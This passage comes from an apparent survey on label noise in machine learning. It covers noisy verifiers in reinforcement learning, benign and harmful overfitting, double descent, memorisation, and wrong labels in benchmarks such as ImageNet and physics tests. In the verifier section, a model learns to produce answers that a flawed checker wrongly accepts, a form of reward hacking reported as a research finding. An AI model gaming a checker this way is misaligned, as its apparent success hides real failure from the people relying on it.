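Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested programming instead. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and evaluated the model on 90 others with reliable tests. To add noise, they randomly selected groups of answers to the same problem and reversed the results for every answer in each group. At noise rates of up to 20%, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the score after training without noise, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. With so few problems and training runs, the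 uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every comparison within it. If this happens with probability r, the average gradient is (1 − 2r) times the clean one, so it still points in the right direction as long as r is below one half. Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a problem came up, so a problem that misled the model in one epoch would probably help it in the next.

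Lv and colleagues also found that the pattern of the noise mattered. Reversing individual answers or test results at a rate of 10% lowered the best scores by about 3 to 5 points, more than reversing whole groups did. They had expected errors in individual answers to be nearly harmless. Most of the settings in this comparison had only one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

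Zhu and Kang, by contrast, concluded that models tolerate wrong labels poorly. Earlier researchers had trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong and found that it did almost as well as with correct ones. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed a correct answer written in a different form. A systematic check removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these than after training on correct answers. It did about as well when the researchers rewarded it only for putting its answer in the right format as it did with the wrong answers.

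The damage increased steadily with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training methods with half the answers wrong, and all five did 3.1 to 7.3 points worse than ordinary training on clean data. One of them, forward correction, failed even though the researchers gave it the true noise rates.

Ordinary human mistakes caused similar losses in accuracy. Five language models, with between 32 and 685 billion weights, learned to write database queries from either the original 600 examples or the corrected versions. Those trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate on a separately corrected test.

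These results conflict less than they appear to, because the percentages describe different kinds of noise. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the results showing that training tolerates noise come from randomly reversed labels, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model tended to give. Such an answer is wrong every time the problem comes up, and the model can easily learn to repeat it. A developer therefore can't tell from a figure such as "40% noise" whether training will succeed.

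A checker that consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer can do more damage than a much higher rate of random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did consistent rejections of correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to use other formats. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, accuracy stopped improving too early with one word and fell almost to zero with another. In the second case, the checker had made few mistakes at the start, but its error rate rose during training as the model learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepted.

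Correction methods help most when the noise fits their assumptions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards are reversed and adjusts the training signal to compensate. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. In another study, a small language model rechecked about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, to estimate how many were correct. Forward correction with this estimate raised the score by 10.8 points, from 20.4 to 31.2, when the researchers added the errors themselves, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from a real checker. The survey found no tests of either method against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

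Repairing the checker can be more effective. In one of the surveyed studies, correcting the 18 worst sets of programming tests cut the number of wrongly accepted programs by about half. A reliable checker can also help even if it is impractical to use at every step. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent loss of accuracy into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

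## Networks that fit every label and still predict well

Large neural networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which researchers call interpolation. Many of these networks still predict new cases well, even though capacity bounds and noisy labels both seem to be reasons not to fit the training data exactly.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Nothing in a photograph now helped to predict its label, so they expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot. Training time rose only by a small factor, and the networks learned practically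 all the random labels. These are the results without weight decay or other regularisation:

| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 0% | 14.3% |
| | | random | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 0% | 23.9% |
| | | random | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 0% | 47.6% |
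| | | random | 0% | 89.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives a test error of 90%. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

A network can fit every label with fairly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The network combines the d numbers into a single score that differs for every training input. It has n hidden units, and each switches on just below the score of one training input. The input with the lowest score activates only the first unit, so that unit's weight can be set to give the correct output. The next input activates the first two units, so the second weight can be set to correct its output without changing the first input's. The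 same step works for each remaining input in order of score. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of what the networks in the table have.

These results make the capacity bound useless for such networks. A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the family of models must hold for every source of data, including one with random labels. The Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, so any valid bound for its family at this sample size must be about 90 points or higher. The same network's gap was 14 points when it learned the true labels, far below any such bound.

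Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the reply that training can reach only a small, low-capacity part of what a network could represent. The experiment rules this out, because training reached models that fit the random labels. They also point out that noise alone is enough to make the classical limits fail. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model disagrees with 10% of new labels from the same source. A model with no training error therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error on such labels, however many examples it learned from, so a limit on this gap that shrinks towards zero with more data cannot hold.

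Regularisation doesn't explain the good predictions either. Weight decay and random image cropping together lowered the Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%. With weight decay, Inception could still fit random labels perfectly, although AlexNet couldn't. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

### Double descent

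In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as models become more flexible. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended this curve to much larger models and named the resulting pattern double descent. The rise ends at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit every training label. Beyond it, test error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

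One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of random features, which are randomly chosen functions of the image that stay fixed during training. With 10,000 features, the model fitted the training images exactly but was useless for recognising new digits. As the number of features grew further, the error on new digits fell below the best result of any smaller model, and a model with unlimited features did best. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and a network with one hidden layer produced similar curves. The network, trained on 4,000 digits, reached an exact fit at about 40,000 weights because it had to fit ten outputs for each image.

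Linear regression gives the shape exactly. Suppose a model has N training cases and k independent inputs, each normally distributed with the same variance, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Training minimises the squared error. If many sets of weights fit exactly, it chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the smallest-norm solution. The noise in the training labels then adds this much to the average squared error on new cases:

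$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{N-k-1} \;\;\text{if } k < N-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{N}{k-N-1} \;\;\text{if } k > N+1$$

For 100 training cases, it gives:

| Inputs (k) | Training labels fitted exactly? | Error added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0.11σ² |
| 50 | no | 1.02σ² |
| 90 | no | 10σ² |
| 98 | no | 98σ² |
| 102 | yes | 100σ² |
| 110 | yes | 11σ² |
| 200 | yes | 1.01σ² |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11σ² |

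Near the threshold, the training data almost completely determine the weights that fit every label. Some combinations of inputs hardly vary in the sample, so matching the noise requires very large weights on them, and those weights ruin the model's predictions on new cases. With many more inputs than cases, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest weights changes much less when the noise changes.

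*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent mostly to variance, and warns that it doesn't mean larger models always predict better. In the last row of the table, the noise does little harm, but the model has learned little. With ten times as many inputs as cases, the smallest-norm solution gives each input on average only a tenth of its correct weight, and misses 90% of the predictable variation.

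Researchers disagree about how general the double descent curve is. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Curth and others in which the curves for several methods return to the classical U-shape when capacity is measured by an effective number of parameters. That work doesn't cover deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory of double descent.

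### How much harm a perfect fit does

The hospital's memorising table had a high true error because it returned 0 for every unfamiliar patient. Suppose the hospital keeps the table but changes that default to a majority vote among past patients with the same main risk factor. The training error is still zero, and the true error is now about as low as it would be with the vote alone.

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared a program of this kind with four common methods. The label depended on one input, the other 16 were irrelevant, and random flips made 15% of labels unpredictable. All five methods learned from 4,096 examples and had a training error of about 0.1%.

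| Method | True error above the irreducible 15% |
|---|---|
| Stored labels, with a vote for new inputs | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

These differences are not visible in the training errors. Nikolaou explains them by how much each method's prediction for a new input would change if it were trained on a different sample. All five methods fit the noise in their training labels, but that noise has little effect on the first two methods' predictions for new inputs.

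Researchers call interpolation benign when noisy labels do almost no harm to true error, tempered when the harm is limited and roughly proportional to the noise, and catastrophic when the model fails completely. The standard example of tempered overfitting is the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose the inputs fully determine the correct answer, a random 10% of the training labels are flipped, and data are plentiful. The nearest past case then has the same correct answer as the new one, but its label is wrong 10% of the time, so the rule misclassifies about 10% of new cases. If the new labels have the same noise, the formula for uniform flips gives a measured error of 18%. Ranade and Sahai (2026) note in *The Fourth Quadrant* that this is close to twice the lowest possible error of 10%.

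A vote among the five nearest cases is wrong only when at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens for 0.9% of new cases. Its training error is about 9.8%, because correct labels usually outvote the flipped ones. In this example, the perfect fit is about eleven times as likely as the vote to be wrong about a new case.

### Hiding noise in weak directions

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the smallest-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. For this to happen, the inputs must vary a lot along a few directions (weighted combinations of inputs), which carry the useful pattern, and only a little along a very large number of others.

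Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, ten strong directions with a variance of 1, and a million weak directions with a variance of 0.00001 each. Every case has its own random pattern across the weak directions, and the patterns of any two cases hardly overlap. To fit an error ε in one label, the model can add a small multiple of that case's pattern to its weights. This changes the prediction for that case by ε and the prediction for any other case by only about ε/1,000. The 1,000 adjustments have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they change a new prediction by about 3% of the typical size of the noise. This raises the squared error by about 0.001σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise.

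The weak directions can also absorb part of the useful pattern. Their variances add up to only 10, against 1,000 cases, so the model gives the strong directions about 99% of their correct weight. If the variances added up to 1,000, the model would give the strong directions only about half of that weight.

Bartlett and colleagues turned these requirements into exact conditions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in order of size, and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

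$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both measures equal their number. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times the number of cases n. Directions up to k\* count as strong and the rest as weak. With the largest variance fixed at 1, overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as n grows:

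$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0$$

The first condition keeps the weak directions from absorbing too much of the pattern. The second requires few strong directions compared with the number of cases, and the third requires many more weak directions than cases. In the example, the ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}) to the error. The theorem gives a lower bound of the same form, so noise harms the predictions of any model that breaks the second or third condition.

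Other details of the data and method matter too. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), a method that minimises the sum of absolute weights can behave very differently on normally distributed inputs than on others. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) proves that overfitting can remain benign when a linear classifier has a constant term, but the proof sometimes requires more dimensions, especially when labels are noisy.

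Sometimes a linear model must fit its training data badly to predict well, even without noise. Ranade and Sahai show this in an artificial setting where inputs have one useful direction, of variance 100, and many irrelevant directions of variance 1. Every training label is 1, and errors are scaled so that always predicting 0 has an error of 1. With 500 examples and 50,000 irrelevant directions, the exact fit gives the useful direction half its correct weight and has a test error of 0.25. Doubling all the weights lowers the test error to 0.01, but the model then predicts 2 for every training example, so its training error rises from 0 to 1. With only 15 examples, the best linear combination of them has a test error of 0.25, although it predicts about 26 for each training example.

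### Where a perfect fit does lasting harm

The theorem for linear regression requires the number of weak directions to grow faster than the amount of data, but many practical problems have a fixed number of inputs. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) consider models that pass through every noisy training label and are otherwise as smooth as possible, or nearly so, with smoothness measured by the size of a function's derivatives. They prove that, for a certain range of smoothness measures, the true error stays above the irreducible error by at least a fixed amount, however much data the model has. With three inputs and squared derivatives, for example, the result covers a measure that uses derivatives up to the second order.

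The proof is geometric. Among n training points in a fixed number of dimensions, each typically has about 1/n of the space to itself. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the correct value immediately, so it is wrong in a region around that point. More data shrink each region, but the number of wrong labels grows in proportion, so the regions still cover about the same share of the space. The result depends on the preference for smoothness. Karhadkar and colleagues cite other work in which methods that fit noisy data exactly still approach the lowest possible error when the width of each point's influence is chosen suitably.

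Image networks can also get worse as they fit their training data. In *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label, and its validation loss did not rise. But when they trained a larger network, ResNet101, on ImageNet for 160 epochs instead of the usual 90, the validation loss rose as the network fitted the training images more closely. Part of that rise could come from greater confidence in the same mistakes rather than from additional mistakes, because loss depends on both.

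Wen and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet network had too few weights for its data, about ten weights per image, and that many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete. They proved that a linear classifier with a fixed ratio of weights to examples predicts well after fitting clean labels exactly. With noisy labels, its error stays above a positive constant however much data it has, while early stopping can bring it close to zero. When they flipped 10 to 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet18's validation accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, more steeply with more noise.

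### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, reached a different conclusion about large networks. They took 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles from CIFAR-10. They kept the true labels for the cats and dogs, and labelled each automobile "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks could learn a general pattern to tell cats from dogs, but could learn the automobile labels only by memorising them. Throughout training, the researchers recorded the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs and the share of automobile labels the network had not yet learned.

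The experiments compared networks with about 1, 10 and 100 adjustable weights per training image. Most runs were repeated about 30 times, and training lasted 1,500 epochs. Networks whose image features stayed fixed at random values, along with smaller or shallower trained networks, behaved as the classical account predicts: their error on new animals fell at first, then rose as they memorised the automobiles, so early stopping would have helped. The larger networks with four or more layers did best on new animals after they had learned every automobile label, and further training worsened their predictions only slightly.

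Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then varied the set-up:

- They trained five deep networks with a different loss and with randomly cropped and flipped images. All five learned every random label, and their error on new animals stayed close to its lowest value.
- They gave the random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead of to automobiles. The deeper networks again did best after memorising them, although with the original loss some then got visibly worse.
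- They changed the number of images, the size of the batches and the share of random labels, which went up to 80%. One deep network fitted all the random labels in every case without a large rise in error afterwards.

Early stopping would have helped these networks little, but the error at which they levelled off still rose considerably with the share of random labels, because a larger share left fewer correctly labelled examples to learn from. The training loss also stayed above zero, so although the networks assigned every training image its given label, their outputs did not match the labels exactly.

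To find out how this could happen, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and each training example. In their model, a share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. When there are many inputs, the similarity measure behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, with strength μ₁, learns the rule that examples share. The other, with strength μ⋆, can fit individual examples with little effect on predictions elsewhere. The outcome depends on whether μ₁/μ⋆ is above or below a critical value:

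$$c(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

This is about 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%.

If the ratio is above the critical value, fitting the random labels distorts the shared rule, so the error on new cases eventually rises and early stopping helps. If the ratio is below it, the error keeps falling until the fit is exact, but too much of the fit goes into individual examples for the result to be the best possible. At the critical value, training to completion gives a lower error than any other kernel in the family achieves at any stopping time. The critical value doesn't depend on the number of examples.

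Missing the best stopping time can do little harm. For one similarity measure, early stopping helped only when more than 26% of the labels were random, and the gains marked on the chart reach only 0.4 percentage points. A model can also reach the lowest error on new cases without a perfect fit. If μ₁/μ⋆ is too high, the right penalty on the weights gives exactly that error while leaving some training loss.

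The theory keeps the similarity measure fixed, but a deep network learns features during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know how networks arrive at features with a favourable balance, or how much depth, size and the training method each contribute. Their results also conflict with the sharp fall in accuracy that Wen and colleagues saw on noisy CIFAR-10. A shortage of weights probably doesn't explain the difference, because a standard ResNet18 has over 200 weights per CIFAR-10 image, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found little harm late in training in deep networks with about 100 per image. The studies also differ in their number of classes and training schedules, and neither isolates the cause.

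### Why rare cases may need memorising

In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that memorising labels can be necessary for good predictions. Many datasets contain a few common types of example and many rare ones. If a type appears only once in training, a model can't learn its label by averaging over similar examples. It also can't distinguish a mistake from the only sample of a type that will come up again.

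Suppose 1,000 rare diseases each affect one patient in 10,000, so together they account for 10% of patients. In a sample of 10,000 patients, about 368 of these diseases will appear exactly once, and those 368 will account for about 3.7% of new patients. If knowing one disease doesn't help to identify another, a model that ignores diseases it has seen only once will misdiagnose nearly all of these new patients. A model that memorises the single examples can be right whenever the stored label is correct and the new patient resembles the old one. Some single examples will be oddities, but memorising them does little harm because almost no new patient will resemble them.

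Feldman expressed this as a lower limit on error. In the simplified case where types are unrelated, if a type appears only once in the training data and the model gets that example wrong, the true error rises on average by the type's expected share of future cases. In the example, each such mistake adds 1/10,000, and getting all 368 wrong adds about 3.7 percentage points. The argument is weaker when every type appears many times in the data, or when a rare type follows the same pattern as common ones. It also doesn't justify fitting a wrong label on an example of a common type, because the other examples of that type can show the right one.

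Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who had led the random-label experiments, then tested the idea on image networks. They defined how strongly a network memorises an example as the chance that it gives the right label when trained with that example, minus the chance when trained without it. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. Many of the strongly memorised images were unusual views of an object, while others were ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers also found pairs in which a memorised training image made the network much more likely to recognise one particular test image, usually a very similar one. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number at random.

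The experiments support the claim that memorising some examples helps on real images, but they don't show that a network should fit every label, because some of the memorised images were mislabelled. Feldman argues that a learner often can't tell useful rare examples from mislabelled ones, so a method that memorises neither will lose accuracy on the rare cases.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

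Memorisation alone can't explain good predictions, because the hospital's table memorises everything and still predicts poorly. The most popular explanation is that, among the many models that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find simple ones. For linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero weights provably reaches the smallest-norm solution, even though the training objective doesn't penalise large weights. Belkin and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in networks. A larger family of models contains more that fit the data, so the simplest of these can be simpler than any that fit the data in a smaller family.

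Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves to ten points. With 40 random features, the exact fit had a norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother. They describe choosing the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that agrees with the evidence. In other versions of the theory, a simple model is one that a short computer program can describe. These accounts all explain why a very large family of models need not predict badly and why more weights can help.

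Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this kind of simplicity differs from the classical theory's. Capacity is a property of a whole family of models, and theorems connect low capacity with a small generalisation gap for any source of data. Smoothness, small weights and short descriptions are properties of individual models, and the researchers know of no comparable theorem connecting any of these properties with good prediction. They think the name "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle of reasoning.

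The simplicity of a single model also depends on how one describes it. Suppose a linear model has one training case, with two inputs equal to 1 and a label of 1. The smallest-norm solution gives both inputs a weight of 0.5, so it predicts 1.5 for a new case with inputs 2 and 1. If the second input is instead recorded in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times as large. The smallest-norm solution then relies almost entirely on that input and predicts about 1.01 for the same new case. Both models fit the training case exactly, and each has the smallest norm in its own units, so a preference for small weights is not enough to choose between them.

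Some theorems look like exceptions. One group uses the size of a trained model's weights to bound the gap between its training and test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these results still concern the family of all models with weights of that size, and that the bounds are usually too large to be useful for interpolating networks. Another group gives useful bounds for networks that can be compressed into short descriptions, but these bounds are small only if compressible models fit the data, which is itself an assumption about the problem.

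The results on linear regression and smooth functions fit this objection well. Bartlett and colleagues prove that smallest-norm solutions predict well, but only when the inputs vary in the right way. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, under other conditions, a preference for smooth functions does lasting harm. Simplicity may still explain why networks succeed on photographs, but only if someone can also explain why simple models suit photographs.

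Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to supply that missing explanation. The first is to assume that the world is simple, but this is hard to defend as a general claim. The second is to point to how people collect and organise data, which may leave simple patterns for a model to find. The third is to study each field separately. Batterman and Woodward, whom they cite, take this approach and argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

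The third approach doesn't offer one principle for every problem, but it has some experimental support. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and others, who found that the bias of common networks toward simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. Hospital records are usually tables, so a hospital can't assume, based on results with images, that a model that fits the data on every past patient will predict well for new ones.

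## Wrong labels and repeated use in test sets

Test error is the usual evidence that a model predicts well, and the main evidence in favour of networks that fit every training label. But it also depends on labels, which usually come from the same people, records or automatic procedures as the training labels. If some test labels are wrong, even a perfect model has a test error above zero, and a model that has learned the labelling mistakes can score better than a more accurate one. Test error also becomes less reliable when developers keep using the same test set to choose between models.

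### How 50 wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels in a test set are wrong. Model A learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes, so its answers often match the wrong labels on those 50 items. Model B's answers match them less often.

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 950 right labels | 870 | 890 | 950 |
| Matches with the 50 wrong labels | 40 | 10 | 0 |
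| **Score on the original labels** | **91.0%** | **90.0%** | **95.0%** |
| Correct answers on the 50 mislabelled items | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| **Score on the corrected labels** | **87.5%** | **92.5%** | **100%** |

Model A scores one point higher than model B on the original labels. Correcting the 50 wrong labels puts model B five points ahead, although neither model's predictions change.

Only 950 of the 1,000 original labels are right, so a model that scored 97% on them would have matched at least 20 wrong ones. Near the top of the scale, a higher-scoring model can therefore be worse.

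Correcting 5% of the labels can change any model's score by at most five points, so it can change the difference between two models by at most ten. A lead of more than twice the share of wrong labels therefore survives correction. A smaller lead may not, but a reversal like this one usually requires labelling mistakes that one model has learned and the other hasn't. Uniform random label flips only shrink the expected difference between models, as the formula for noisy labels shows.

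### Errors in ten well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five paid online workers judge each flagged item, or each of a sample of flagged items in the two largest collections. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule. The share of wrong labels in a whole collection averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the quick sketches of QuickDraw. In ImageNet, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images.

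These figures are minimum estimates, because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests that close to 20% of all the labels have problems. In more than half of the problem cases the experts found, however, the image showed two of the categories and the label named only one. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether an incomplete label counts as wrong.

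Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 ImageNet networks on both the original and the corrected labels. The ranking hardly changed over the whole test. On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large network, from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Part of this reversal is to be expected, since a network that matches an image's wrong label can't also give the right one. The correction method may also have favoured ResNets, because the alternative labels that workers could confirm came from a ResNet-50.

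The large networks matched more of the wrong labels, even though they had never trained on those images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may be better at learning systematic mistakes in the training labels, or that their developers may have chosen designs that did well on the faulty test. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The mislabelled images with a clear correction made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall ranking much. If their share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

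### Physics questions with wrong answers

Label errors matter more as models improve. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, they make little difference when a model is wrong about 30% of items, but when it is wrong about only 2%, most of its apparent mistakes may be label errors.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six tests on which leading language models had seemed weak. For four of the tests, the physicists reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed every question they had the expertise to cover. They assigned 308 apparent errors to three causes:

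| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Automatic grader rejected a right answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

One faulty question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data, yet the key listed 33 nanoseconds as correct. In another case, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

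Such faults also distorted comparisons between models. On PHYBench, where most of the apparent errors came from the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After the researchers removed faulty questions and changed the grader, the models scored 89.9% and 90.2%.

Some of these increases are probably too large because of how the questions were selected. In four of the tests, the physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so any faulty questions on which it happened to match the key stayed in. Removing questions that a model usually fails also raises its score, whatever the reason for removing them. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, doesn't have this problem, because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to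 87.2%.

The physicists did not always agree. In the four tests with selected questions, two reviewers checked 196 of the cases and agreed on the cause in 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

One of the six tests consisted of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions written by experts in many subjects. Of the 202 physics questions without images, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to answer 98 correctly in up to five attempts. The reviewers blamed the question or its answer key in 86 of these cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. They did not check the other 104 questions, so if their judgements were right, at least 43% of the 202 had a faulty question or answer key.

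Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this increase follows from removing the questions, because 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 right answers, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The result therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to call those questions faulty.

Ansari and colleagues cite two other audits of the exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. HLE-Verified, a 2026 project, reported that scores rose substantially after experts corrected the questions. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A model's scores on the original exam and HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable, because a difference could come from better answer keys, a different mix of questions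 or both.

### Word meanings and a real reversal

A test of word meanings is a clearer case of corrections changing which system comes first. For each word in a sentence, a system must choose the right meaning from a dictionary-like list. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, started from 4,917 items that earlier researchers had already corrected. They flagged 363 items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then judged these independently, without knowing which meaning was the existing label or which a model preferred. If at least two agreed on a meaning, it became the label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

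In one example, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the old label for "study" was the activity of investigating. All three lexicographers chose the meaning "written report", because the next sentence mentioned a report.

The researchers did not run the systems again. They scored the same answers against the original labels, the earlier corrections and their own:

| System | Original labels | Earlier corrections | New corrections |
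|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

SANDWiCH, a system trained specifically for this task, scored higher than both language models on the original labels but about ten points lower than them on the newest labels. The last round of corrections relabelled 211 items. As a result, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers that had been marked wrong were marked right, and 5 that had been marked right were marked wrong.

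GPT-5.5's gain is partly a result of the method. The lexicographers could change a label only if most versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed it, so GPT-5.5 could lose few items. Claude Fable 5 is a better check, because it came out after the researchers had chosen the items. It gained 177 items and lost 17, so the improvement wasn't limited to the model that flagged the labels. Labels that GPT-5.5 accepted could still be wrong, and the lexicographers didn't check a random sample of them.

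### Finding errors from the pattern of answers

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for suspicious labels in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items. Item response theory comes from school and psychological testing, and estimates the ability of test takers together with the properties of each question. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so a label that stronger models match less often may be wrong.

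Their formula for the chance that a model of ability θ matches the label of item i is

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1, so that the chance of matching the label rises towards 1 as ability increases, and again with d fixed at 0, so that it falls towards 0. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the answers better.

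The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, using assessments from several strong models, judged that 81% of them had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Many errors came from older benchmarks whose labels were copied into new ones without being rechecked. Others came from mechanical rules, such as one that always ranked a very short answer above a detailed one with an inserted mistake, even if the short answer was less useful overall.

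These percentages depend on the judgment of one language model, which may make the same mistakes as the 114 models. The pattern can also appear when a label is correct, if strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer while weaker ones choose at random. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which items people should check than for correcting labels automatically.

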